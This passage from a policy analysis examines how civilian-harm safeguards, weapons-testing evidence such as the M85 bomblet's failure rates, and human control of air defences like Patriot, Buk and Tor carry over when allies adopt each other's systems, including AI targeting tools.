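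The Netherlands did change course. In the Ministry of Defence's formal response, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2025), the government accepted the inquiry's work, and the minister apologised and promised improvements. Two weeks later, the ministry located video that the inquiry had never seen, recorded by a Dutch aircraft the morning after the attack. The ministry told parliament that the commission had reopened its investigation and delivered an addendum in January 2026. Even information the Dutch had gathered themselves had not reached the people who needed it.

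### The American programme, and what allies kept

During the Dutch inquiry, the United States was trying to fix similar weaknesses in its own forces. In August 2021 an American missile in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives, seven of them children. Partly in response, the Pentagon adopted a civilian harm mitigation and response plan in 2022, with 133 actions that were to be completed by September 2025.

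The plan put specialists inside the regional commands to study where civilians lived, question proposed targets and investigate reported deaths. Some served as a "red team", whose job is to look for reasons a planned strike might be a mistake. According to the Stimson Center (2024), the Pentagon had filled nearly all of the plan's 166 posts by October 2024.

The programme was also meant to reach other countries. Staff were to assess each ally's or partner's ability, willingness and record in limiting civilian harm, which would have given Washington some of the information it lacked in Yemen. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that officials did not complete the standards for these assessments until October 2024. On 17 January 2025, three days before a new administration took office, they issued interim guidance on helping allies. The effort to spread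 restraint abroad therefore had almost no time to work.

Even the American commands had not all adopted the programme by then. In February 2025, more than two years into the programme, the Inspector General counted five of ten combatant commands with a draft policy of their own. Most commands had not carried out strikes recently, and the Inspector General concluded that they needed common standards for identifying targets and training against bias.

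Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), originally a ProPublica investigation, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then asked the commanders to choose between a 65% reduction in staff, a small office in Washington and abolition. Nine chose the smallest cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command argued that the work "enhanced our precision and accuracy, making us more lethal".

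The commanders appealed to self-interest by arguing that a restraint that mainly protects civilians also stops their own forces from wasting weapons on the wrong target, but this did not save the programme. Its staff fell from a little under 200 to about two dozen, and Central Command's team fell from 16 to one. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which only Congress can abolish, survived with nine people instead of about 40. Wes Bryant, a former section chief there, said the administration kept it mainly so it could say it was following the law (Turse, 2026, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*).

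By the Pentagon's count, the United States killed 153 civilians in its 2025 bombing campaign in Yemen. Senators have asked whether the cuts contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Programme staff told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a full team would have prevented these deaths.

The Pentagon may restore part of the civilian protection programme it cut. In April 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a programme of 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported it. The proposal was still under discussion at the end of August, according to Connecticut Public's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026).

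Some allies have continued working to reduce civilian harm without the United States. The United States helped found an international contact group on civilian harm, and the Department of Defense's *Readout of International Contact Group Meeting on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* lists nine other members, including Australia, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that the group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 with no American delegation. The Netherlands has also released data on its strikes against the Islamic State and is revising its policy with advice from civil society groups.

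Meetings and policy reviews show that these governments still want such rules. They are weaker evidence of whether an ally could now do for itself what the Dutch relied on the Americans to do in 2015. An ally that kept its red card holder but still got its casualty estimates from Central Command would be relying on a much smaller American staff.

### Automating the estimate

Palantir's software already automates parts of this work, such as searching the no-strike list and comparing weapons, and the shrinking American centre has added to it. According to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), the centre developed a map layer on civilians for Maven Smart System and adapted it to work with NATO partners' systems. It also built an AI assistant that, in one exercise, cut by 97% the time staff needed to validate information about civilians.

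That saving doesn't show that the tool is accurate, but a faster estimate would have helped in some of the cases above. A tool could redo a seven-week-old estimate just before an attack, if it had new images or reports to work from. A check that takes seconds could also cover targets that come up while an aircraft is in the air, where the coalition's safeguards in Yemen were weakest. It could have saved the people in the funeral hall only if the officers who ordered the attack had been unable to proceed without running it.

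Errors in the data are more dangerous, because the estimate also influences who approves the strike. Suppose a general must approve any attack expected to kill five or more civilians. The software estimates four deaths, based on ten registered residents in the flats beside the rocket workshop. But 20 displaced people have moved in since the last survey, so the same casualty rate would mean 12 deaths. Because the estimate is below five, a more junior officer approves the strike, and the general, who was the person most likely to notice the mistake, never sees it.

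An ally that receives only the final number is in the same position as the Dutch at Hawija. It would do better if the software also showed the age and source of the data, and if its own analysts could rerun the estimate with their own information. It would also need to know what the model leaves out, such as explosives stored in the building. The map layer needs people to update it, and the team that does this can shrink even as the software spreads to every allied headquarters.

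Automation could also produce evidence that nobody had in Yemen. A program can record whether someone searched the no-strike list, what the search returned and who went ahead anyway. If the coalition had used such a tool and shared the records, American officials could have told whether a planner bombed the bridge without checking the list or after seeing it there. But the force using the software would hold those records, so a supplier that wanted to see them would have to insist on access before handing over the software.

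## Testing norms: when results from one army do not hold in another

An armed force that takes over another's targeting software usually gets an assurance that it works. At best, that assurance rests on a test, and a test supports only a narrow claim. For example, *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports that in 2006 Norwegian testers fired artillery shells containing 9,408 small bombs of a type called the M85, and 104 of the bombs, about 1.1%, failed to explode. That rate is for bombs from that stock, fired from those guns onto flat, hard gravel. A buyer cannot tell from it how the same bombs will perform in a muddy field, after years in a damp store, or when a tired crew fires them from a different gun.

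Buyers tend to remember a weapon's tested failure rate and forget the test conditions. In 2004 Norway told a UN meeting that it would accept no bomblet with a failure rate above 1%, "regardless actual climatic conditions and regardless the terrain in the target area". A test on gravel could not show that a bomblet would meet that standard in every climate and terrain.

### A bomb that was supposed to fail 1% of the time

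A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs called bomblets. Any that fail to explode, known as duds, lie on the ground until someone clears them or sets them off by accident. Israel Military Industries developed the M85 because American bomblets failed so often. Its main fuze is meant to fire when the bomblet hits the ground. If it doesn't, a slow-burning charge is meant to destroy the bomblet a few seconds later.

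Companies in Germany, India, Romania, Switzerland, Turkey, Britain and the United States made all or part of the M85 under licence, and Finland and Norway stockpiled it. Many of these states repeated the claim that fewer than 1% of the bomblets failed.

British forces fired 102,802 of these bomblets in southern Iraq in 2003, and their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. A Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked around Basra usually saw two to four duds from each shell of 49 bomblets, or 4% to 8%, but nobody kept systematic records. For 100,000 bomblets, raising the failure rate from 1% to 10% would increase the number of duds from 1,000 to 10,000. A team that clears 20 a day would then need 500 days instead of 50.

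The assurance may also have changed how troops used the weapon. Human Rights Watch, which King and colleagues quote, concluded that the promise of a low failure rate had lulled British forces "into taking less care when using it".

### Counting duds in Lebanon

Better evidence came from southern Lebanon, where Israel fired M85s during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. Norway's foreign ministry paid for the study by King, Dullum and Østern. King is a former British Army bomb-disposal officer, Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and campaigned against cluster munitions.

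Israel had not said how many M85s it fired or where, so the team worked from the debris. Each shell carried 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing and a part from its base. The team counted these to estimate how many bomblets had fallen on a site, and clearance teams searched on and below the surface for the duds. The team identified 19 M85 sites, studied six in detail and reached a firm failure rate at three.

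| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East of Aytarun | At most 4 | 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Together, that is 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or nearly 11%. The team left out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low, because those failures had little to do with the bomblet. But those failures also leave duds that farmers can find, and including them would have raised the rate at Bafliyah to 25%.

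The sample was small and included only places where someone had already found a dud, so it left out shells that worked perfectly. This would exaggerate the failure rate, but probably not by enough to matter. If each bomblet had a 1% chance of failing, about 61% of single shells would leave no duds at all. The remaining shells would leave 1.26 duds on average, an apparent failure rate of 2.6%, which is still far below what the team found.

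Other estimates were lower. Chris Clark, who ran the UN's mine-clearance programme there, told Inter Press Service that the average was at least 6%. At one site, a clearance organisation estimated 1.5% to 3% after a partial search and recommended a fuller one. So the evidence for about 10% is strong at the three sites but weaker for the war as a whole, which King and colleagues did not claim to measure.

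Users of the weapon objected that nobody could calculate a failure rate without Israel's firing records. The debris count largely resolves this objection. Switzerland said it had modified its own version, but King and colleagues reply that small design changes would not affect most causes of failure.

The manufacturer told an Australian Senate inquiry in 2007 that the M85's "hazardous dud rate" was 0.06%. This rate counts only duds whose fuzes have fully armed, on the theory that the others are safe. Norwegian testers checked the theory by putting 93 unarmed M85 duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded. Even by the manufacturer's measure, the rate in Lebanon was about 5%, because roughly half of the duds there were armed.

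### Why the tests looked better

Governments trusted the M85 because of its self-destruct device, but the Norwegian tests they relied on, though unusually thorough, hardly tested that device. The main fuze nearly always worked on hard gravel, so only 35 of the 9,408 bomblets reached the point where the device had to fire, and it worked in 26 of them. Without it, the failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

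The failure rate also depended on the gun. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, and the extra force damages fuzes. With the strongest charge in the Norwegian tests, the failure rate rose to 1.47%. The longer barrels on some British, German, Swiss and Israeli guns can fire the same shell even faster, at 930 metres per second instead of 791. An army with those guns could not safely rely on the Norwegian results, even if those results were reported honestly.

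The measured failure rate is also subject to chance. If each bomblet fails independently, 104 failures in 9,408 trials are consistent with a true rate from about 0.9% to 1.3%, so even one of the largest tests of its kind could not show whether the bomblet met a 1% limit.

These differences do not fully explain why the rate was ten times higher in combat than in the tests. The ground in southern Lebanon was mostly hard, the gun crews were professionals, and the bomblets were only slightly older than those tested in Norway. Nobody outside the Israeli army knows which charges its crews used. The study shows that the test result did not hold in combat, but not which difference mattered most.

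Like the M85, two older American bomblets appear to have failed more often in use than in tests. They failed in 3% to 14% of tests, according to Human Rights Watch. Norwegian People's Aid considers 20% or more realistic, based on its experience of clearing them (*NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*).

### The effect on the treaty

The study appeared a few months before governments met in Dublin in May 2008 to finish a treaty on cluster munitions. Some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that had a self-destruct device or failed less than 1% of the time in tests. The treaty they adopted has no exemption based on a failure rate. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each one weighs more than four kilograms, seeks out a single target and has electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. The M85 does not qualify because it weighs only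 about 300 grams.

Norwegian People's Aid's *NPA side event at the 13th Meeting of States Parties* credits the study with a key role in the campaign. Norwegian People's Aid co-published the study, so it is judging its own work, though the outcome is consistent with its claim. The study probably helped to defeat the exemption, but it did not start the movement for a ban, which was already well under way. According to a Human Rights Watch timeline, Norway suspended its use of cluster munitions in May 2006 to test them further, and in November extended the suspension until there was a treaty.

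King and colleagues also explain that a 1% rule would have been hard to enforce because each state would have tested its own weapons on ground it chose, and few would have published the results. A rule that AI targeting software must be "95% accurate" would have the same weakness unless it also specified the images, places and operators to be used in testing.

### Why AI models lose accuracy on unfamiliar data

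An image-recognition model learns which visual patterns usually go with each label in its training pictures, and some of those patterns may have little to do with the object itself. If most of the tanks in the training pictures stood in desert, the model may rely partly on the colour of the sand or the tracks behind the vehicle. Snow hides the tracks and changes the tank's outline, so the model may miss a tank that a soldier would recognise.

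Language models have a similar problem with text. A model trained on few reports in a certain dialect, or on few of another army's abbreviations, may make a plausible guess at what they mean. Its summary will read as smoothly as a correct one, so the officer who reads it gets no warning that the model guessed.

Engineers call this weakness brittleness. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that varied training data does not remove it. In their hypothetical example, developers train a system on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each time they adjust the model to do better in those tests, they may make it worse in the tropics without noticing, because they don't test it there. The paper, which argues for regulation, explains how performance could fall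 but does not measure a loss.

The best-known military example is early Maven, whose accuracy at identifying tanks fell by half in snow. Those figures became public in 2024 and are now out of date, because image recognition has improved a great deal since then. An ally that buys Maven today should expect better results, but no comparable figures for the current version appear to be public to show how much better, or how far accuracy still falls in bad weather.

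A test result can also mislead when the model performs exactly as it did in the test. Suppose a model detects 90% of rocket launchers and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary trucks as launchers. The testers show it 1,000 of each. It flags 900 launchers and 10 trucks, so about 99% of its alerts are right. An ally then uses it in a region with 10 launchers and 10,000 trucks, where it flags nine launchers and 100 trucks. Only about 8% of its alerts are now right, because launchers are much rarer there than they were in the test.

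An analyst who has read the test report may expect nearly every alert to be real and so check them only lightly. The adopting force has to estimate how common its targets are to know how much checking the alerts need, and the supplier cannot test that for it.

Software is easier to test than a bomblet in one respect, because testers don't have to dig duds out of the mud. A force can run the model on recorded video from its own region at little cost, provided someone has established what the video shows.

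### Testing again after every update

A shell made in 1990 still has the same design in 2006, although its parts have aged, whereas developers may replace an AI model every few weeks. An update that improves a model's average performance can still make it worse at one task, such as telling an ambulance from an army truck at night, so a test of the old version does not establish how the new one will behave.

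To retest properly, a force would keep a set of labelled images that the developers have never seen. It would run each new version on them and compare the results for each combination of terrain, weather and target, because a system can fail in snow and still have a good overall average. With 200 images per combination and an accuracy of about 90%, the margin of error is roughly four percentage points, so the test would reveal only large drops. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and ten kinds of target make 200 combinations, which would require 40,000 images.

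A computer could process the test cases quickly, but people would have to collect and label them and regularly replace some. If developers see the scores after every round and adjust the model to raise them, the test set gradually stops measuring how the model handles new cases.

The force would also need to test the analysts who use the tool. They may have learned where the old version tends to go wrong, and a new version may fail in places they no longer check. A trial with planted errors would show whether they miss such failures, but it would take them away from their work for a day or more. A force that gets an update every fortnight would be tempted to skip the trial. A reasonable compromise is to run the automated comparison after every update and repeat the trial only after a major change or when the comparison turns up something odd.

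### The American test office

Allies that can't do all this themselves may rely on the United States. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether American weapons work in realistic conditions. It mostly oversees tests that the armed services run, and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. Its independence is important because the people who run a programme have an interest in seeing it pass.

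DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says that testing must keep pace with AI and that the Pentagon cannot test every combat situation live. The office wants to rely more on simulation, contractors' tests and data from systems already in service, and to measure how much work and frustration a system causes its operators. This approach would suit software that changes often, but it needs expert staff.

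Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office in May 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, and had risen to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173. Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

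The Pentagon argues that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts save money. The armed services still run their own tests, but the cuts have left fewer people outside each programme who can question its results. Many newer systems may get none of that scrutiny. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's faster purchasing routes, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

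In June 2025, House appropriators asked Hegseth to explain the cuts (Bertuca, 2025, *House appropriators question cuts to independent weapons testers*). The joint House and Senate spending agreement for 2026 expressed concern about the cuts, though ArcaMax noted that this language was not binding. Congress also passed a binding requirement that the Pentagon request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

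This achieved little. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists $348.7 million for operational testing in 2025 and $336.1 million in 2026, so Congress kept the money almost level. But the office still had only about half its former civilian posts in January, and the Pentagon requested $112.4 million for 2027, a cut of two-thirds.

A Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the same office responsible for checking that military AI works in realistic conditions (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Congress had not settled the 2027 defence budget as of 23 November, according to Beinart's *Coons* (2026).

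The office has also become less useful to outsiders. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that the office had taken all its public reports off its website. A close ally may still get classified results, but a smaller customer has lost one of the few independent sources on whether an American system works.

### What allies pass on to one another

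A supplier can give an ally a certificate stating that a system passed, explain how it ran the test, or share the results. The certificate is the easiest to share because it reveals the least, but it is also the least useful to an ally with different terrain or equipment, because the ally can't tell which conditions the test covered. NATO has been working on a certification standard for AI, and the standard's value to members will depend heavily on whether the certificates state those conditions.

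With the M85, allies did share more than certificates. Norway let Britain test its bomblets on the Norwegian range in 2005, and 2.3% failed. Norway also published its own 2006 results and openly discussed their quality, which King and colleagues describe as rare.

The British government had good evidence but did not use it well. In 2006 the defence ministry combined the 2.3% with the 0.74% from acceptance tests and announced an overall rate of 1.9%. This average mixed two different kinds of test, so it was not an accurate rate for either. *Out of Balance* (2011), a report by the British campaign group Article 36, accuses the government of ignoring the field data it had and repeating the manufacturers' lower figures. The group opposed the weapon, but the averaged figure supports part of its complaint.

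AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, offers a partial example for AI. In April 2023 the three countries flew drones together in England to find and track military targets. The British government said that they exchanged AI models and retrained some of them during flight. This shows that close allies can share models quickly, but not that they also share records of where each model fails. A model retrained in flight also differs somewhat from any version tested on the ground.

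An ally that receives only a certificate of a model's accuracy can still check it with its own images. Suppose Australia receives a vehicle-recognition model certified as 92% accurate, based mostly on European images. Australia labels 400 images from its own north, and the model gets 300 right. That is 75%, with a margin of error of about four points, so chance does not explain the gap. Australia could ask for a retrained model, restrict the tool to conditions where it does well, or require a second analyst to check its output. The test might take a small team a few weeks. Australia would also need an officer with the authority to delay the tool if it failed.

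## Human control when automated air defences changed hands

Even well-tested systems make errors that testing missed, and armed forces rely on people to catch them. Air-defence crews have had this job for decades. Their systems detect and classify objects in the sky and can attack them within seconds, while an operator supervises. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites an estimate that 89 states operate such systems. American crews failed to catch two fatal errors in 2003, and crews using Russian-made launchers later destroyed airliners over Ukraine and Iran.

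### From a radar track to a launch

The computer joins successive radar echoes from one object into a track and works out the object's speed, height and direction. It compares the track with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles, and may also check where the object came from and whether it is following a route reserved for friendly aircraft. A missile profile that is too narrow misses a missile flying slightly slower than expected, while one that is too broad also matches aircraft.

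The system can also send a coded radio question, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). The right reply shows that an aircraft is friendly. If there is no reply, the object could be an enemy aircraft, a missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. An airliner also has a transponder, but it can't send the right reply without the military force's secret codes.

The crew sees the object only as a symbol on a screen, which shows how the computer has classified it. What the crew must do next depends on the mode, as Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* for the American Patriot system. Hawley is a US Army psychologist who worked on air defence for more than 35 years.

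| Patriot mode | To fire | To hold fire | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The operator authorises the attack | The operator withholds authorisation | The system does not fire |
| Automatic, with launchers ready | The operator need not act | The operator must stop the attack | The system fires |

A confused operator who freezes therefore spares the aircraft in one mode and destroys it in the other.

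Operators in both modes are prone to automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight relative to other evidence. They may act on a wrong output despite information that contradicts it, or miss something because the machine did not flag it. But if a system is usually right and the crew has no other evidence, trusting it is reasonable, even when its output turns out to be wrong. Before attributing an error to automation bias, an investigator has to establish what else the crew knew, or could have found out in time.

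### The American record: Patriot in 2003

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. According to Hawley, that much automation made sense in a nuclear war but not at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews in its guidance not to use the automatic mode.

That restraint ended in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews switched to automatic because ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step. The Army credited Patriot with destroying 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, while a congressional inquiry put the figure below 9%. The Army nonetheless grew so confident in the system that it reduced its crews' training and experience. A country copying American practice would have learned to avoid the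 automatic mode in 1985 but to rely on it ten years later.

Late on 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew received no IFF (identification friend or foe) reply from the aircraft and fired in self-defence.

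The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight contributory factors. The battery's computer used a profile that covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado coming in to land fitted it. The aircraft's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery had also never loaded a simpler IFF code that all coalition aircraft used.

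The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's path changed.

US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the command's investigators found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but judged the rules too weak. Another army that copied the American procedures exactly would therefore have risked the same mistake.

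After the Tornado was shot down, commanders added a human check. They kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before a missile could launch. The check depended on officers remembering that, in automatic mode, a launcher could fire once it was made ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot.

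The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But the board thought the system's largely automatic operation, and training that told operators to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were fighting. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. If the system had mistaken one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, compared with nine correct ones.

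The board recommended more operator control, better IFF and better links between air-defence systems. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, wanted Tornado cockpits to warn crews of every kind of IFF failure. The strictest change required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the Air Force before firing. Hawley, whom Bode and Watts quote, said the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", because crews facing a ballistic missile have too little time to ask for permission.

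The Army quickly imposed a rule that limited the machine, but made much less progress in preparing crews to question it. Bode and Watts report that crews got somewhat longer courses of much the same kind, and that the Army did not run a series of training tests as planned.

### Flight MH17: a launcher without its network

On 17 July 2014, a missile from a Soviet-designed Buk system destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. International investigators concluded that the launcher came from Russia, fired the missile from territory held by pro-Russian separatists, and then returned to Russia. Russia denies involvement. In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence for their part in the attack.

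A Buk battery normally consists of a vehicle with a large search radar, a command vehicle and several launchers. The launcher that hit MH17 was apparently alone in a field near the town of Snizhne. Its own radar was enough to find and hit an aircraft, so the crew could fire without the rest of the battery.

Normal procedure would have given the crew much more information. The search radar shows a wider area, and a command post connected to civilian air traffic control can match a track with a scheduled flight. A launcher operating alone could check whether an aircraft returned a friendly identification signal, but an airliner would not send one. Steven Zaloga, an expert on Russian weapons, said a crew with only the launcher would know only that something was flying at 33,000 feet. Some experts also suspect that older Buks were poor at recognising civilian aircraft, because their designers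 expected them to be used in an all-out war with NATO.

Investigators have not publicly identified the crew, and outsiders don't know whether it used an automatic mode. Some experts think the crew mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Ukraine had lost more than ten military aircraft over the region in the previous four weeks, so the crew had reason to expect another. Ukraine had also left the airspace open at the airliner's altitude, and nearly all airlines kept using it.

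The crew's identity also affects what the case shows about diffusion. If separatists fired the missile, they had received a launcher and some training, which US Secretary of State John Kerry said Russia had given them. If Russian soldiers fired it, the weapon never changed hands in the usual sense. Either way, the launcher crossed the border without the parts of the battery that would have helped its crew recognise an airliner.

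### Flight PS752: permission that never came

Iran bought 29 Tor-M1 systems from Russia in 2005. Early on 8 January 2020, one of them fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, and all 176 people on board died. A few hours earlier, Iran had attacked two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected the United States to strike back.

Iran first denied that a missile had hit the aircraft, then blamed human error. Its officials later said that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so it showed every object's direction wrong by more than 100 degrees. An error of 100 degrees would make an aircraft due east of the launcher appear slightly west of due south. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport could then look like something flying in from elsewhere.

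According to the Iranian commander responsible for the unit, his forces had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles, and the operator mistook the airliner for one. The operator was supposed to get approval from higher command and tried to, but the message did not get through because of either jamming or heavy network traffic. He had about ten seconds to decide, and he fired without approval.

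Procedure therefore required a second person's consent, but the Tor could fire without it. Its designers built it to work alone from a vehicle, which is useful when an enemy has cut communications. If it had needed a code from headquarters, as a nuclear weapon with a permissive action link does, the unit could not have fired when its message was lost. But it would also have been defenceless against a real cruise missile.

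Critics doubt that misalignment and a lost message are enough to explain the shootdown. An expert whom Bode and Watts cite pointed out that the aircraft's speed, altitude and position in a civilian corridor should have identified it as civilian. The air-power analyst Justin Bronk suggested that a frightened crew with poor training or little experience had made a series of wrong assumptions. Canada and Ukraine have also disputed Iran's account. Most of the public evidence on what happened inside the vehicle comes from Iran's government, whose forces shot down the aircraft and which had already given one false explanation.

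The crew also probably did not trust the computer too much. Bode and Watts think the Tor was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have classed it as one. If they are right, the operator misidentified the airliner himself. He may have relied too heavily on the Tor's compass, but he had already been warned to expect a cruise missile.

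### Stress or transfer

Fear and haste might explain these disasters regardless of where the weapons came from. The best evidence is from July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis air-defence system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the captain heard that it was descending. The crew failed to use correct information on its screens, which is the opposite of automation bias. The Pentagon's investigation named combat stress as a likely factor.

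A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane. The Sides was not in the gunfight, so the contrast fits the stress explanation. But the design of Aegis also contributed. The system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The Navy later changed the displays, which suggests that stress was not the whole problem.

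Stress helps explain why a crew expects an attack, but not why it lacks the information that would correct the mistake. In the Tornado, MH17 and PS752 cases, each crew was poorly connected to people who could see more of the sky. The US Army crew in the Tornado case was using its own country's weapon, so the mistake can happen without a transfer. A transfer can make it more likely if the recipient gets launchers without the network that normally goes with them, as apparently happened in Ukraine. Iran had owned its Tors for about 15 years, long enough to develop its own training and alignment checks, so its failures are hard to blame on the sale.

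The 2003 war allows a rough comparison between the United States, which developed Patriot, and the countries that bought it. Four coalition partners operated 22 of the roughly 60 Patriot units there, but American units were responsible for both shootdowns. This is only weak evidence that the partners were safer, because there would be about a 40% chance of both being American even if every unit were equally likely to make such a mistake. The partners' batteries may also have faced fewer friendly aircraft. But the comparison does not support the idea that adopting forces inevitably do worse.

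Later incidents do not settle the matter either. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024, and Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026 (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). To compare the two countries fairly, researchers would need to know how many friendly aircraft each unit had tracked and what its crew could see.

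Patriot has continued to spread, and 18 countries now operate it, according to CSIS's *Patriot*. Armed forces seldom publish their rules for opening fire, so outsiders can't tell how many of these countries adopted the American corrections. The rule that the Air Force must approve each shot would be especially hard to copy, because it requires a reliable link to a command post that tracks every friendly aircraft.

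### Did air defence lower the standard?

Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied five shootdowns. Bode's argument that armed forces have come to accept a weaker form of human control began with this research. She and Watts argue that designers automated one task after another, often through software updates, and that the operator went from aiming a gun to watching a screen. Officials continued to call this human control. After a disaster, they blamed the operator or adjusted a procedure, then continued to automate.

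E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* calls such habits "non-deliberative practices", which develop through designing, testing and using weapons rather than through negotiation. The clearest support for the argument comes from American law, which since 1987 has required an "affirmative human decision" before certain missile defences use lethal force. The law does not define the phrase, and Hawley thinks the Army could meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

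The claim that human control used to be better is harder to defend. In July 1943, Allied gunners off Sicily aimed their weapons themselves and still shot down 23 American transport aircraft. Bode and Watts mention Korean Air Lines Flight 007 as similar to their own cases, but a Soviet fighter pilot shot down that airliner in 1983 after following it and receiving orders from the ground. People had plenty of control over both attacks. Automation took away time and involvement that earlier crews had not always used well.

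The choice of cases also limits the argument. Bode and Watts studied well-known failures because those left the most evidence about what operators did. Such cases can show how human control fails, but not how often, or whether operators stopped many other mistaken attacks that nobody reported.

The official response to the 2003 deaths also counts partly against Bode and Watts, because it does not look like quiet acceptance. The Defense Science Board asked for more human control, and the Air Force permission rule made Patriot less useful in order to protect friendly aircraft. Bode and Watts reply that such changes were tactical and did not lead governments to reconsider automation itself. The limited reform of training supports their reply.

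Some critics question whether more human control would be better. War on the Rocks argues that a person in the loop sometimes makes a system work less well, such as when a ship is defending itself against a very fast attack. If a missile will hit in six seconds, an operator who spends five of them thinking may lose the ship. A low standard of human control may be acceptable for that task but not when the target is an aircraft still several minutes away.

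The evidence therefore supports the narrower conclusion that armed forces have long accepted a person's formal presence as sufficient human control when they think speed requires it. It does not show that this standard spread from air defence to slower decisions. A manual or procurement document that cited air-defence practice to justify quick approval in another kind of attack would be better evidence of such a spread.

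### From launches to recommendations

A person using an AI decision-support system approves a recommendation rather than a launch, and often has more time, because a target such as a building will still be there in an hour. The strongest excuse for a minimal check, that a missile is about to hit, therefore seldom applies. But a heavy workload can cut the review time per target until the analyst is nearly as rushed as a Patriot crew.

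More time helps only if the analyst can use it to learn something new. Suppose the software marks a truck as a rocket launcher, and the analyst sees only the marked image and a confidence score. Ten more minutes with the same image may add little, but a second camera, a report from nearby troops or a record of earlier traffic might show that the truck belongs to a farm. A force that buys the software without these other sources leaves its analyst in much the same position as the Buk crew, with a target on the screen and little other information to check it against.

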